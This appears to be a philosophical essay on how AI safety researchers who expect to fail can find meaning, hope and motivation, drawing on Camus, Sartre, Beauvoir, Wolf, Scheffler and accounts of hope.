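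Hill answers that protest can separate a person from a group that is doing wrong and put her on the side of its victims. If she belongs to the group, her silence may count as support, which she has a reason to refuse even if the group never notices. That reason is weaker for a stranger because she has no connection to the group to break.

The same question came up about the 2003 London march, in which 1.5 million people protested against the invasion of Iraq. Britain joined the invasion anyway. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest* (2023) is a reply to an article by the philosopher Jonathan Parry. Both writers think that a protest can be worthwhile without changing policy, but they disagree about why.

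Hill's reason applies to only some kinds of work. It can explain why an employee should object to what her company is doing, but not why she should spend ten years on a technical problem she doesn't expect to solve. It also gives her little reason to protest repeatedly. Once she has made her position clear, repeating it each week will not distance her much further from the company's actions, so if she continues, she probably hopes to persuade someone.

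### Is it self-regarding?

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may find this view self-absorbed, because the Stoic is worrying about whether she acted well while billions of people are in danger. The philosopher Bernard Williams called a motive like this "moral self-indulgence". Someone who helps others mainly in order to be generous is focused more on her own virtue than on the people she helps.

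Defenders of virtue answer that a good person doesn't usually think about her virtue. Suppose two people visit a friend in hospital. One goes because he is worried about her, and the other because he wants to be a loyal friend. We would normally call the first the better friend, although he hasn't thought about loyalty. In the same way, a good archer looks at the target and not at her own posture. We can judge her by how she shoots without supposing that she shoots to be judged well.

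This reply works well for Aristotle, whose doctor wants her patient to recover. It is awkward for the Stoics as Klein understands them, because their archer doesn't desire to hit the target. Brennan gives them a partial answer, since his wise man has a plain impulse towards the health he pursues. But even this wise man regards health as indifferent, and the friend in hospital might reasonably want more than that.

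The reply also limits how a pessimist can take encouragement from her own good conduct. She can look back on a hard year and be glad that she acted well. But if she starts choosing projects for that feeling, she is no longer aiming to make AI safer, and she may pick work that feels noble over work that helps.

These views still disagree with consequentialism when acting well would lower the odds of success. Imagine a campaigner who could raise a treaty's chance from 3% to 4% by telling politicians that disaster is certain within two years, which she doesn't believe. Yudkowsky would tell her to stop calculating, but if she were somehow sure that the lie would do no other harm, a consequentialist would have to take the extra percentage point seriously. Kant would tell her not to lie, however many lives depended on it. Someone who cares about both honesty and those lives may find neither answer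 easy to accept.

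## Acting without hope: absurdist and existentialist answers

The Stoics could accept any outcome because they thought a wise god had arranged it. In the 1940s three French writers, Albert Camus, Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, asked how a person should act if nobody has arranged anything. In the preface to *The Myth Of Sisyphus And Other Essays*, Camus (1955) says he wrote the title essay in 1940, "amid the French and European disaster". Germany defeated France that summer, so he and his first readers had experienced defeat themselves.

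### The absurd

Camus starts with suicide, which he calls the only truly serious philosophical problem. He ranks questions by what people do about them. Galileo took back his claim that the earth moves as soon as it endangered his life, and Camus thinks he was right in a sense, because the claim wasn't worth dying for. But some people die because they have decided life isn't worth living, and others die for the ideas that give them a reason to live.

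The feeling of absurdity can begin on an ordinary working day. A man gets up, takes the streetcar, works, eats, works again, goes home and sleeps, and does the same every day until he asks why. He wants his life and the world to make sense as a whole, but can't find anything that makes them do so.

Camus defines the absurd as the clash between the human demand for meaning and a world that gives none, so it exists only while both the demand and the world do. He compares it to a man with a sword attacking a group of machine guns. The absurdity comes from the gap between what the man intends and what he is about to meet, not from the man or the guns on their own.

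Camus concludes from this that someone who has recognised the absurd must not solve the problem by removing one side of it. Suicide does this by removing the person, and religious faith, as he sees it, by removing the demand for an explanation. The Danish philosopher Kierkegaard found that reason couldn't make sense of existence, and called for the sacrifice of reason to God. The Russian philosopher Lev Shestov reached the same point and said that what reason couldn't explain was God. Camus calls such a step a leap, because it doesn't follow from the argument, and he calls the whole manoeuvre "philosophical suicide". He accuses Edmund Husserl, who was not a mystic, of leaping to eternal reason rather than to God.

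According to Camus, people usually evade the absurd through hope, either for another life or in some great idea that is supposed to give this life a meaning from outside. He also says that even if life has no meaning, it doesn't follow that life isn't worth living, though people tend to confuse the two judgements.

The rule is the weakest step, because a person can admit that something is true without having to keep it true. A doctor who finds that her patient has a fever has no duty to preserve the fever. Camus quotes with approval a remark that the important thing is to live with one's ailments and not to be cured, but he gives little reason to prefer the ailment. His complaint about Kierkegaard still has force, since Kierkegaard may only have ignored the absurd without ending it, but it is less convincing against someone who honestly loses interest in whether the universe has a meaning.

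### Revolt, freedom and passion

Camus says that revolt is one of three things that follow for a person who stays aware of the absurd. To revolt is to know that your fate will crush you and refuse to be resigned to it. His model is a man condemned to death who doesn't consent to dying.

She is also free. Most people live for "someday" and shape themselves to the role they are preparing for, such as father, engineer or post-office clerk. Without a future to prepare for, she can drop these roles. She also lives with passion, trying to be conscious of as much of life as possible. Camus thinks sixty years of clear awareness are better than forty, however deeply the forty are felt.

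One of his examples is a "conqueror", someone who commits himself to political struggle. The conqueror says he likes lost causes because there are no victorious ones. He knows he will never remake humanity, but thinks he must act "as if" he could. He would still prefer to win.

The most famous example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a mountain forever. Each time he reaches the top, the rock rolls back down. Camus is interested in the walk down, when Sisyphus can think about what he is doing. The gods meant this knowledge to be part of the torture, but Camus thinks Sisyphus can overcome his fate by scorning it. Camus concludes that "one must imagine Sisyphus happy," because the rock and the fate are his own and the struggle is enough to fill his heart.

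A researcher who expects to fail could learn from this that knowing the odds needn't spoil the work. But Camus gives her no reason to choose AI safety. The seducer Don Juan, another of his examples, faces the absurd as squarely as she does. Camus says that all experiences are equivalent, so duty is as legitimate as anything else, and that "one can be virtuous through a whim". An engineer who knowingly makes AI more dangerous could be just as lucid and rebellious. The essay may still help with motive, and perhaps with the sense that one's life is one's own.

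### Irony instead of defiance

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "The Absurd" (1971) that Camus had put the clash in the wrong place. He also rejected the common argument that life is absurd because nothing we do will matter in a million years. By the same reasoning, he replied, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He added that a longer life wouldn't help, because a life that is absurd for seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever.

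Nagel also denied that every reason needs a further reason to justify it. Nobody needs a theory of the meaning of life to justify taking an aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove.

He thought that absurdity comes from a clash within ourselves. We can't help taking our lives seriously, but we can also step back and see that everything we take seriously is open to doubt. Even if the universe gave us a purpose, we could step back and doubt that too. A mouse can't step back in this way, so its life isn't absurd.

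Nagel found Camus's defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. He argued that if nothing matters from a cosmic point of view, then that doesn't matter either, so there is no need for defiance. He recommended irony instead of heroism or despair.

Irony is a sensible response to feeling cosmically unimportant. But pessimists about AI usually have a more ordinary problem, which is that they expect people to die. They can smile at how seriously they take their jobs and still want to prevent those deaths, for the same sort of reason anyone would pull a child's hand away from a hot stove. If Nagel is right, they can do the work without thinking of themselves as tragic heroes.

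### Rieux's never-ending defeat

In the 1955 preface, Camus says he has moved beyond several positions in the essay. His novel *The Plague* (1947) is about people whose work has an obvious point. Its hero, Bernard Rieux, is a doctor in the Algerian city of Oran, which the authorities seal off during an epidemic. For months he can do little more than diagnose patients and send them away from their families. His friend Tarrou, who has organised teams of volunteers, tells him that his victories will never last. Rieux knows this and says the plague means "a never-ending defeat" for him, but he doesn't think that is a reason to stop fighting.

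Rieux, the doctor in Camus's *The Plague*, makes few speeches about fate. He says the way to fight a plague is common decency, which for him means doing his job. The narrator doesn't want to overpraise the volunteers, and compares them to a teacher, whom nobody congratulates for teaching that two and two make four. This attitude has less in common with Sisyphus's scorn for his fate than with Nagel's point that taking aspirin for a headache needs no further justification.

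The novel also depicts revolt. Rieux and a priest, Paneloux, watch a young boy die slowly of the plague. Paneloux suggests that perhaps we should love what we can't understand. Rieux answers that he will never love a scheme of things in which children suffer like this. The two men still keep working together.

In *The Rebel* (1951), Camus asked whether the absurd justifies murder, having argued earlier that it doesn't justify suicide. He reasoned that anyone who rejects suicide treats life as good, and that if one's own life is good, other people's lives are too. A slave who finally disobeys is claiming that his master has crossed a limit, and that limit protects other people as well. Camus summed this up as "I rebel, therefore we exist." A rebel who kills whoever stands in his way therefore attacks the solidarity that gave him a reason to rebel.

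Camus illustrated the limit on violence with Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian revolutionary who in 1905 held back from bombing a grand duke's carriage because there were children in it. The example is uncomfortable because Kaliayev killed the grand duke two days later, and Camus still admired him for accepting that he must die for it. The limit therefore doesn't rule out violence altogether. Yudkowsky's warning against desperate acts is a reason for people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe to want a stricter rule.

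### A bathtub and a lake

Sisyphus will fail however well he pushes, because the gods have fixed the result, but the outcome of AI safety work is still open. He also gets to reflect each time he walks back down the mountain. An AI safety researcher won't have that chance if humanity loses, because the contest happens only once.

In an essay on Franz Kafka, Camus tells a story about a madman fishing in a bathtub. A doctor asks him whether the fish are biting, and he replies, "Of course not, you fool, since this is a bathtub." A researcher who gives her project a 1 in 10,000 chance of success still has some chance, so unlike the madman, she has reason to choose her problems and methods carefully. If she decides that the struggle is enough by itself, she may stop checking whether her work is helping and end up "trying to try". Rieux, the doctor in The Plague, is a better model for her because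 he cares whether his patients recover, although his situation differs from hers in that he loses patients one at a time and the city survives.

It is less clear whether Camus would let her work for a small chance of success, since he tells her to give up hope. Parts of the essay suggest he wouldn't. He writes that everything that makes people work and get excited uses hope, and that a person who understands the absurd is indifferent to the future. He also says Sisyphus would feel no torture if the hope of succeeding kept him going at every step. Someone who pushes because the rock might stay up this time seems to have the kind of hope Camus rejects.

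Other parts of *The Myth of Sisyphus* seem compatible with working toward an unlikely success. The hope Camus defines at the start is for another life or for an idea that will justify this one, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster is neither. He says the absence of hope has nothing to do with despair, and his conqueror would like to win. In *The Plague*, Rieux tries an experimental serum on a dying boy because nothing else is left. It fails, but the serum begins to save people later in the epidemic.

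On this second reading, Camus objects to counting on success, or to needing it to find today's work worthwhile. His essay on Kafka describes someone who does need it, the land surveyor K. in *The Castle*, who spends the novel trying to get the castle's officials to accept him. When K. telephones the castle, he hears confused voices and vague laughter, and that is enough to keep him hoping. A campaigner who can only keep going after an encouraging headline is somewhat like K.

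The second reading fits the novel better and is more useful. But it is incomplete, because indifference to the future is an odd attitude for someone working to ensure there is one.

### Sartre's train

Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) is clearer about what acting without hope allows. He first gave it as a lecture in Paris in October 1945, partly to answer Communists who said his philosophy led to "quietism", or doing nothing because nothing can work.

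He replied by using "despair" in an unusual sense, to mean relying only on what depends on your will and on the probabilities that make your action possible. If he is expecting a friend by train, he counts on the train arriving on time, because his plan involves it. But he shouldn't rely on any possibility that has no bearing on what he does, since no god is adjusting the world to suit him.

Marxists told Sartre that he should rely on other people to complete the revolution after his death. He answered that he could count on comrades whose movements he knew, much as he counted on the train, but not on strangers or on human goodness. After he died, he said, some people might decide to establish fascism, and the rest might be cowardly enough to let them. He still thought he should commit himself and do what he could, and quoted an old saying that "one need not hope in order to undertake one's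 work".

A researcher can follow this and still work for an unlikely treaty, as long as she doesn't count on governments signing it or on humanity always muddling through. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about comfortable improbabilities.

Sartre is less helpful to an engineer who has to choose between plans. During the war, a student asked him whether to stay with his mother, who lived only for him, or leave to join the Free French. Staying would certainly help his mother, whereas his efforts as a soldier might "vanish like water into sand". Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose." An engineer deciding between a job that reliably helps a few people and a long shot at preventing extinction would get the same answer, and she would learn more from even a rough calculation of expected value.

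Sartre also says that a person is the sum of what she does, and that Proust's genius consists of the books Proust wrote. So the researcher can't comfort herself by thinking she would have solved alignment with more time. But he adds that a person is a series of undertakings, and that we shouldn't judge even an artist only by the finished works. The years the researcher spent on a failed project are part of her life, unlike a project she never dared to start.

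### Beauvoir on failure

Beauvoir (1947) argues in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* that there could be no ethics without failure. She writes that "one does not offer an ethics to a God." Likewise, if people were already everything they should be, it would make no sense to tell them what they ought to do.

She means a very general kind of failure. Like Sartre, she thinks people want their existence to be complete and justified, as a god's would be, and can't have this. But they can still enjoy the attempt. When she slides across a field of snow, she delights in the effort to possess it even though she can't. She wants people to admit the failure and choose the effort anyway, which she calls "assuming" the failure.

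When a particular project fails, she says, it is stupid to keep beating your fist against a stone wall. But she calls resignation a sad virtue, because a man who looks back on his early ambitions with indifference turns that part of himself into something dead. The Stoic answer doesn't satisfy her either, because someone who finds a door locked and decides not to want it open keeps his freedom only by emptying it of content. Others, she says, are so afraid of defeat that they never do anything.

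Beauvoir's own answer is to pursue each goal as part of something broader that can continue if the goal is lost. She says that when Van Gogh was ill, he calmly accepted that he might never paint again, because painting had been his way of living and communicating with others, and he could continue that in another form, even in an asylum. She acknowledges that giving up a particular project brings heartbreak, but also sees joy in being free to take up a new one. MIRI's leaders did something similar when they turned from research to policy.

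This only works for people who have a future in which to start again. Beauvoir thought no punishment was more hateful than being forced to do senseless work, such as digging and refilling the same ditch. Her example is the unemployed Italians who revolted in September 1946 after the authorities made them break stones that nobody needed. She thought useless effort was harder to bear than tiredness, and would probably have doubted Camus's claim that we must imagine Sisyphus happy. If Beauvoir is right, discouraged researchers should look for a project with some visible use before trying to change their attitude to their current one.

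### The freedom of others

Beauvoir also gives a reason, missing from Camus's essay, to choose some kinds of work over others. She thinks things have value because free people pursue them. Any one person's projects are limited and end with her death unless other people freely take them up, so a person who wants her own freedom to lead anywhere must want others to be free too. Beauvoir concludes that a person's freedom "can be achieved only through the freedom of others", and she says elsewhere in the book that we must try to free the people through whom the world takes on meaning.

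The argument has a gap, because a tyrant's projects can also outlive him if he has a few willing followers. Needing some free people therefore doesn't commit him to wanting freedom for everyone. But someone who accepts Beauvoir's conclusion has a strong reason to work on AI safety. In her view, AI systems taking control of the future would be a terrible loss even if they killed nobody, because people could no longer start anything that mattered.

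Beauvoir considers the objection that a struggle without final victory gets nowhere, and that anyone who calls it progress is fooling herself. She replies that people set the standards for what is true and worthwhile. If they value a theorem, a friendship or an athletic feat, it has value, and no higher authority can overrule them. She thinks they should not accept failure but fight it constantly, and she quotes the saying "Do what you must, come what may."

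Beauvoir didn't expect her ethics to be soothing. In August 1940, she read Hegel in the national library in Paris and felt a great calm, because his system gives even wars and deaths a place in a larger whole. Back in the street, she found the system useless and wanted to live among living people again. Her own ethics depends on other people. Sartre refused to count on anyone to continue his work, but Beauvoir needs it to be possible that someone will continue hers, and human extinction would rule that out.

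## Whether failed work can be meaningful if no one comes after

Beauvoir needed it to be possible for other people to continue her work. An engineer whose bridge collapses still has that possibility, because other engineers can study the wreckage and build a better one. If AI safety work fails in the way pessimists expect, nobody will be left to learn from it. A researcher may therefore doubt that her work can be meaningful if it fails, and she may also doubt that anything is meaningful if humanity ends soon. These doubts are separate, since a chemist can waste her career even if the world lasts another million years, and a pianist can still give a superb recital a week before it ends.

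### Does meaning need success?

Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argued that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something worth caring about and act on it, such as by creating or protecting it. Someone who happily solves sudokus all day cares about something that isn't worth devoting a life to. A conscript who does valuable work but takes no pride in it doesn't care enough.

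One of Wolf's test cases comes from the philosopher Richard Taylor, who imagined that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and inject him with something that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make his life a good one. Wolf replies that the work is still futile. She suspects Sisyphus is even worse off in one respect, because he must either see something in stone-rolling that isn't there or have lost the ability to notice how dull it is. She also imagines that his stone scares away vultures that would attack a nearby community, but she thinks this doesn't make his life meaningful either if he neither knows nor cares about it.

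So a researcher can't give a useless project meaning by learning to love it. But the example leaves open whether a worthwhile project has to succeed. In another essay, "The Meanings of Lives", Wolf said that it does, at least partly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* (2019), a teaching handout, summarises her three examples of lives that lack meaning:

- The Blob watches sitcoms and drinks beer day after day.
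- The Useless are busy with things that have no value, like a pig farmer who expands his farm only so that he can go on expanding it.
- The Bankrupt work hard at something that seems worthwhile, and it comes to nothing.

One of Wolf's "Bankrupt" characters builds up a company for his children, but new technology makes its product obsolete just before he retires. Another is a scientist who is weeks from a result when somebody else announces it. Wolf concluded from these cases that a meaningful life is one "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value.

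In the book version of her lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2010), she speaks of "active engagement in projects of worth", a phrase that doesn't mention success. In a comment in the same book, the poet and philosopher John Koethe noted that a project's worth could mean either that it is of a kind people value, such as painting, or that it turns out well. He thought Wolf meant the second. Work to prevent human extinction easily qualifies on the first reading, but on the second a pessimist will probably turn out to be Bankrupt.

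### Misguided work and unlucky work

The way a scientist fails matters. If someone else makes her discovery first, the world still gets the discovery, and she loses only her part in it. An AI safety researcher who expects to fail should be delighted to fail this way, because everyone lives if another team solves alignment a month before she does.

A researcher whose work fails might be disappointed even if someone else succeeds. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* argues that someone who wants a meaningful life wants to achieve the good result herself, not only for it to exist. In its example, two scientists, Andy and Beth, both hope to cure cancer, but there is only enough money to fund one of them. This desire is common and mostly harmless, but it does harm when a researcher would rather fail at her own project than help with a better one.

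Another of Wolf's Bankrupts devotes himself to a relationship that turns out to be a fraud. Researchers can be wrong in the same way about the work they care about. Suppose a researcher spends ten years building a lie detector for AI models, but it responds only to the length of their answers. A colleague builds one that works. It catches a dangerous model, but the company ignores the warning and everyone dies. Neither detector saved anyone, but the colleague's would have if the company had listened, while the first could not have helped whatever the company did.

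The first researcher may not be to blame. If nobody could have found the flaw at the time, she had a good reason to do the work, though by Wolf's standard it isn't enough that the project seemed valuable to her. But if she could have found it in an afternoon by comparing true and false answers of the same length, the failure wasn't just bad luck.

### What difficulty adds

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and its product, and that much of its value lies in the use of will and reason that the difficulty requires. If so, a hard attempt that fails should still have some of that value, since the person used the same abilities. Someone who counts only results would see the effort as a downside, because a cure for cancer would help patients just as much if it had been easy to find.

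Both views can be right, because they are about different questions. Patients need the cure and have no reason to care how hard it was to find, but the inventor may reasonably care about that when she looks back on her life.

In *Meaningfulness and Time*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen compares several imaginary lives to see whether people care about more than results and pleasure. James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after two drug dealers shoot each other, and spends the next decade enjoying Manhattan nightlife. Joan, a doctor, raises money for a clinic in Africa and runs it well until soldiers destroy it and kill the staff and patients. She ends up miserable in a repetitive night job. Kauppinen stipulates that the two lives contain equal happiness and asks which it would be better to have lived. He picks Joan's, though he ranks both below the life of Maria, who overcomes a difficult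 childhood and makes important scientific discoveries.

Many people will agree with him about Joan. But her clinic thrived for a while before the soldiers came, so she presumably helped some patients, and the case doesn't show what effort is worth when it achieves nothing. I suspect fewer readers would be sure of the answer if the soldiers had come the night before the clinic opened.

That last judgement is only a guess, and Kauppinen's ranking also rests on intuition.

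Kauppinen's own theory is more useful to a pessimist because it breaks meaning into parts. He says the meaning of any stage of a life depends on how valuable the person's goals are, how far they stretch her abilities, how easily someone else could replace her, and how likely she is to succeed. AI safety work does very well on the value of the goal and on difficulty, and often well on replaceability, since few people do it, but a pessimist would rate its prospect of success very low. Kauppinen also thinks the most meaningful lives produce lasting successes, which requires the world to continue.

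### Does meaning need a future?

In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later published in *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives. Many would also see less point in what they were doing. Cancer researchers, for example, may be decades from a cure, and even an immediate cure would help patients only for a short time.

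The asteroid in this doomsday scenario also kills everyone's surviving family and friends, which might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Humanity is dying out, but nobody has to die early. James's characters grow apathetic and even lose interest in sex, which Scheffler finds broadly plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, perhaps even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal.

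Scheffler concludes that our selfishness has limits, because in some ways the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages but nobody replaces them, and people would call that a catastrophe. One could object that the last generation would merely be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler doubts that having robots to care for them would make them feel better.

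The conjecture is about what people would feel, which leaves open whether they would be right. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes you believe, falsely, that humanity will continue. Most of us wouldn't expect the drug to make our activities worthwhile again, so we seem to think their value depends on humanity actually continuing. He accepts that we could be mistaken, though he finds that hard to believe for cancer research and is less certain about intellectual work.

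### The replies

*Death and the Afterlife* includes replies from several philosophers. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf questioned whether doomsday would undercut people's faith in what they do. She cites Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most viewers think he should do his homework. Scheffler accepts that humanity will die out eventually, so he needs to explain why an end in thirty years should undermine an activity when an end in a billion years does not.

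The explanation is easy for cancer research, because a billion years contain many more patients, but harder for a string quartet. If every activity needed a later generation to give it a point, the last generation's activities would be pointless. The generation before would then have worked for something pointless, and so on back to us. Scheffler avoids this result because he claims only that many activities depend on the future.

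Harry Frankfurt thought that anything people value for its own sake, including much art and scholarship, could keep its appeal even if no one came after. He also asked whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, since natural selection may have given it to us. This second point is weaker because, as Scheffler says of a similar argument, an evolutionary explanation of parental love wouldn't show that it isn't really love.

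Niko Kolodny, the book's editor, called his reply "That I Should Die and Others Live". The title echoes Scheffler's overall conclusion, which NYU Law's *Death and the Afterlife* summarises as saying that we can lead lives full of value only if we die and others live on. The need for our own deaths comes from a separate argument that living forever would also undermine our values. A pessimist about AI can set that argument aside, since her problem is whether others will live.

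Philosophers have continued to dispute the conjecture. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argued that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) disputes Scheffler's argument but points out that the argument, if sound, would give people a strong motive to deal with climate change. People might also replace the projects they lost with others just as worthwhile. Their lives might then be as good as before, though they would still have reason to mourn the lack of successors.

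Scheffler acknowledges that his evidence is a novel and his own sense of what is plausible. People who expect AI to kill everyone soon are a real case closer to the one he imagines. In a LessWrong discussion of how people cope with such beliefs, one commenter said that many of them stay almost perfectly calm and carry on with their usual lives. The commenter had collected no statistics, and some of these people may not fully believe what they say. Most of them also think extinction is probable, while the people in Scheffler's scenario are certain of it. Still, the remark is weak evidence against his view that people would become generally apathetic.

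### Why prevention is different

Even if the conjecture is right, it has exceptions. Scheffler thinks some things would still matter in an infertile world, including relief from severe pain, friendship and the survival of humanity itself. The scenario is distressing only because people still care whether there will be a future. So the doubts that would trouble a cancer researcher don't apply to the aim of preventing extinction. Trying to prevent extinction would be pointless if it were certain, because nobody could then avert it.

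If humanity will probably go extinct, other long-term work loses most of its expected value, but work to prevent extinction loses none. Suppose a treatment will be ready in twenty years and would then save a million lives. If humanity has a 5% chance of surviving until then, the treatment saves 50,000 lives in expectation. But raising humanity's chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, however low the chance was before.

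A person's feelings may not follow this arithmetic. But with a 5% chance, the cancer researcher can work on the treatment in case there are patients to use it, which Scheffler's characters cannot do.

### What is left if it fails

Safety work that fails to prevent human extinction may still have delayed it. Even a short delay would give billions of people more time, and it would surely count as some success in Wolf's sense. But nobody would be able to tell whether there had been a delay, or whose work had caused it.

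The work may also have helped people while they were alive. A method for catching deceptive models might stop some ordinary fraud, and a good supervisor makes her students' lives better even if their careers are short. These benefits can give a failed project some meaning, but they are a poor reason to choose it, because someone who mainly wants to help people now could probably help more of them as a nurse.

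And she will have tried, which may matter even if nobody remembers it. The doomsday scenario suggests that people care about things they will never experience, such as what happens after they die. Someone who accepts that has no good reason to say that an effort loses its worth when the last witness dies. The consolation is modest, and she can enjoy it only beforehand. It also depends on her having made a serious attempt, which the researcher with the untested lie detector can't claim.

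### Someone who wanted to leave a mark

For some people none of this will be enough, because they wanted their work to outlast them. Kaj Sotala raised their problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay about staying sane as the world ends. Yudkowsky says he copes by disliking drama, remembering that the end of the world isn't about him, and simply deciding to stay sane. Sotala replied that this tells people what to avoid, but someone whose sense of meaning depends on the world continuing and on leaving a mark there won't know what to do with their life if there will be nothing to leave a mark on.

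Sotala had asked what would make a life worth living, and someone replied, "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." They added that this was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of a better plan could switch to it. The plan is fair as a minimum, but staying still doesn't make a life worth living.

Other readers gave better answers. One said that someone who wants to leave a mark should presumably devote part of their effort to saving the world. This suits them, since their mark can last only if the world does, but it doesn't help if they expect to fail. Another suggested that they think about contributing to something beyond themselves instead of leaving something behind, since the world is already bigger than they are and helping people today is worth as much as helping people after one's death. This reader suspected that wanting a legacy, apart from the good it does,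 is wanting a false kind of immortality.

Scheffler is more sympathetic to the desire to be remembered. He thinks people have it because being remembered gives them a place in the future, which then seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. They aren't making a mistake, because they know they will be dead. If he is right, a person who gives up hope of leaving a mark loses something real, and nobody should expect to talk them out of minding the loss.

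People who hoped to leave a mark can still ask what they wanted it to achieve. A teacher who wanted to be remembered for her teaching probably also wanted her students to learn, and they can learn this year. Someone who cared only about having their name on something has fewer other reasons to find the work meaningful. Yudkowsky's reminder that it isn't about him would help that person most, but they would probably find it the hardest to follow.

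## What it is to hope when the odds are poor

A researcher may accept that her work could fail and have no lasting effect, but she still has to live through the years before anyone knows whether it did. Sartre thought people could work without hope. Most people would like to have some, and a researcher who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival may wonder whether she can hope honestly.

Someone who thinks AI safety work is unlikely to succeed can still hope that it will, by the usual philosophical definition. A person hopes for something if she wants it and thinks it has some probability, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls this the standard account and quotes a version by J. P. Day. Only certainty about the outcome rules out hope. For example, a fan watching a replay of a match she knows her team won can't hope they win.

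But Day's definition also covers people who seem to have no hope. The philosopher Adrienne Martin, whose book *How We Hope* grew out of work with terminally ill cancer patients, describes two patients, Alan and Bess, who have run out of standard treatments and join a trial of a drug with less than a 1% chance of helping them. They want a cure equally badly and accept the same figure. Bess says the chance keeps her going. Alan dwells on how small it is and says he joined to help future patients. The essay *Hope and Agency* adds Chris, who hears the same figure and despairs, but all three hope by Day's definition.

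Another philosopher, Ariel Meirav, makes the point with two prisoners from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Red and Andy agree that escape is possible and that the chance is one in a thousand, but Red stresses how small the chance is, while Andy stresses that there is one. Two AI researchers who agree on a p(doom) of 95% can differ in the same way, and more argument about the number won't resolve that difference.

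Meirav thought the difference was in how people see whatever is outside their control. Andy hopes because he sees it as good, which Red does not. But people hope to win lotteries without thinking luck is on their side, and a campaigner can hope for a treaty while thinking badly of every government that would have to sign it.

### Picturing success

In *Hope*, Bovens (2021) argues that hope requires mental imagery as well as desire and belief. His example is a fan of the singer Lana Del Rey who would love to see her perform nearby and believes it might happen but hardly ever thinks about it. Bovens says the fan isn't hoping, because to hope she would have to spend some time imagining the songs, the stage and the friends she would take.

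He thinks this daydreaming is useful as well as pleasant. It gives people a rest from their troubles, and it can lead them to think about how to get what they want. A researcher who pictures the year after a treaty may realise that inspectors will need a way to check what a data centre is doing, and start work on one. Imagining success can also change what people want. A journalist who daydreams about a Pulitzer Prize may discover that he really wanted recognition, or that he would rather his articles did some good.

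But despairing people can also imagine the outcome they want. Chris may picture his recovery in detail and find the picture unbearable. Andrew Chignell therefore proposes that hope depends on a particular kind of attention. A hopeful person focuses on the outcome as possible, while a despairing person focuses on it as improbable. This describes Andy and Red almost exactly, and it doesn't require either of them to change his estimate of the odds.

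Cheshire Calhoun's account helps explain why this matters for effort. According to Rioux's summary in *Hope*, people who despair already sense the future as one in which they have failed, so what they do today looks wasted, while hopeful people sense a future that includes success. A researcher may sincerely believe that she ought to finish an experiment and still find it hard to start because she already pictures it as having failed.

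Bovens also thinks hope helps people accept good bets by drawing their attention to the possible gain. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, since he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. Bovens thinks anyone who can afford the loss should take even the single toss, which is worth $50 on average. Nobody gets a hundred tries at preventing extinction, so the argument for the single toss is the relevant one here. Bovens thinks fear does the opposite of hope, drawing attention to the possible loss in a bad bet. A researcher whose tool might also help companies build dangerous systems needs some fear as well as hope.

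### Acting as if the odds were better

*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit, 2004) starts from advice about builders. If you have agreed on a price of $100,000, you should plan the rest of the renovation as if the work will cost $110,000. You may still believe it will cost $100,000, but you set that belief aside when you plan because running out of money would be so bad.

According to Pettit, hope in the full sense is acting as if something you want will happen or has a good chance of happening. It guards against losing heart. Someone with a 10% chance of success may find the figure so depressing that she hardly tries, which makes her chance even lower. If she acts as if her prospects were good, she can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Her mood also stops rising and falling with each day's news. Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve" and finds it in people who survived concentration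 camps and in couples struggling to save a relationship.

Suppose a researcher's project has a 10% chance of working if she works hard and a 2% chance if she doesn't. Thinking about the 10% discourages her, so her real chance is 2%. If she acts as if the chance were 60%, she works hard and gets the 10%. But if a colleague then invites her to join a project with a 25% chance, she will refuse if she still acts as if her own had a 60% chance. Refusing lowers her chance of success by 15 percentage points.

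The builder example makes the idea look safer than it is. A homeowner who plans for an overrun that never comes has $10,000 left, but a campaigner who acts as if governments will sign a treaty has nothing ready if they don't, which is more likely. Pettit's kind of hope is safest for someone who has already chosen what to do, or has no choice, and only needs the resolve to do it, as in most of his examples.

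He denies that such hope involves self-deception. The hopeful person can tell everyone, including herself, that she is acting on an assumption she doesn't believe. He says this involves some make-believe but no lie. He admits that she may ask a friend not to go through the evidence with her, because her hope might not survive it, but he thinks she can do even this without deceiving herself.

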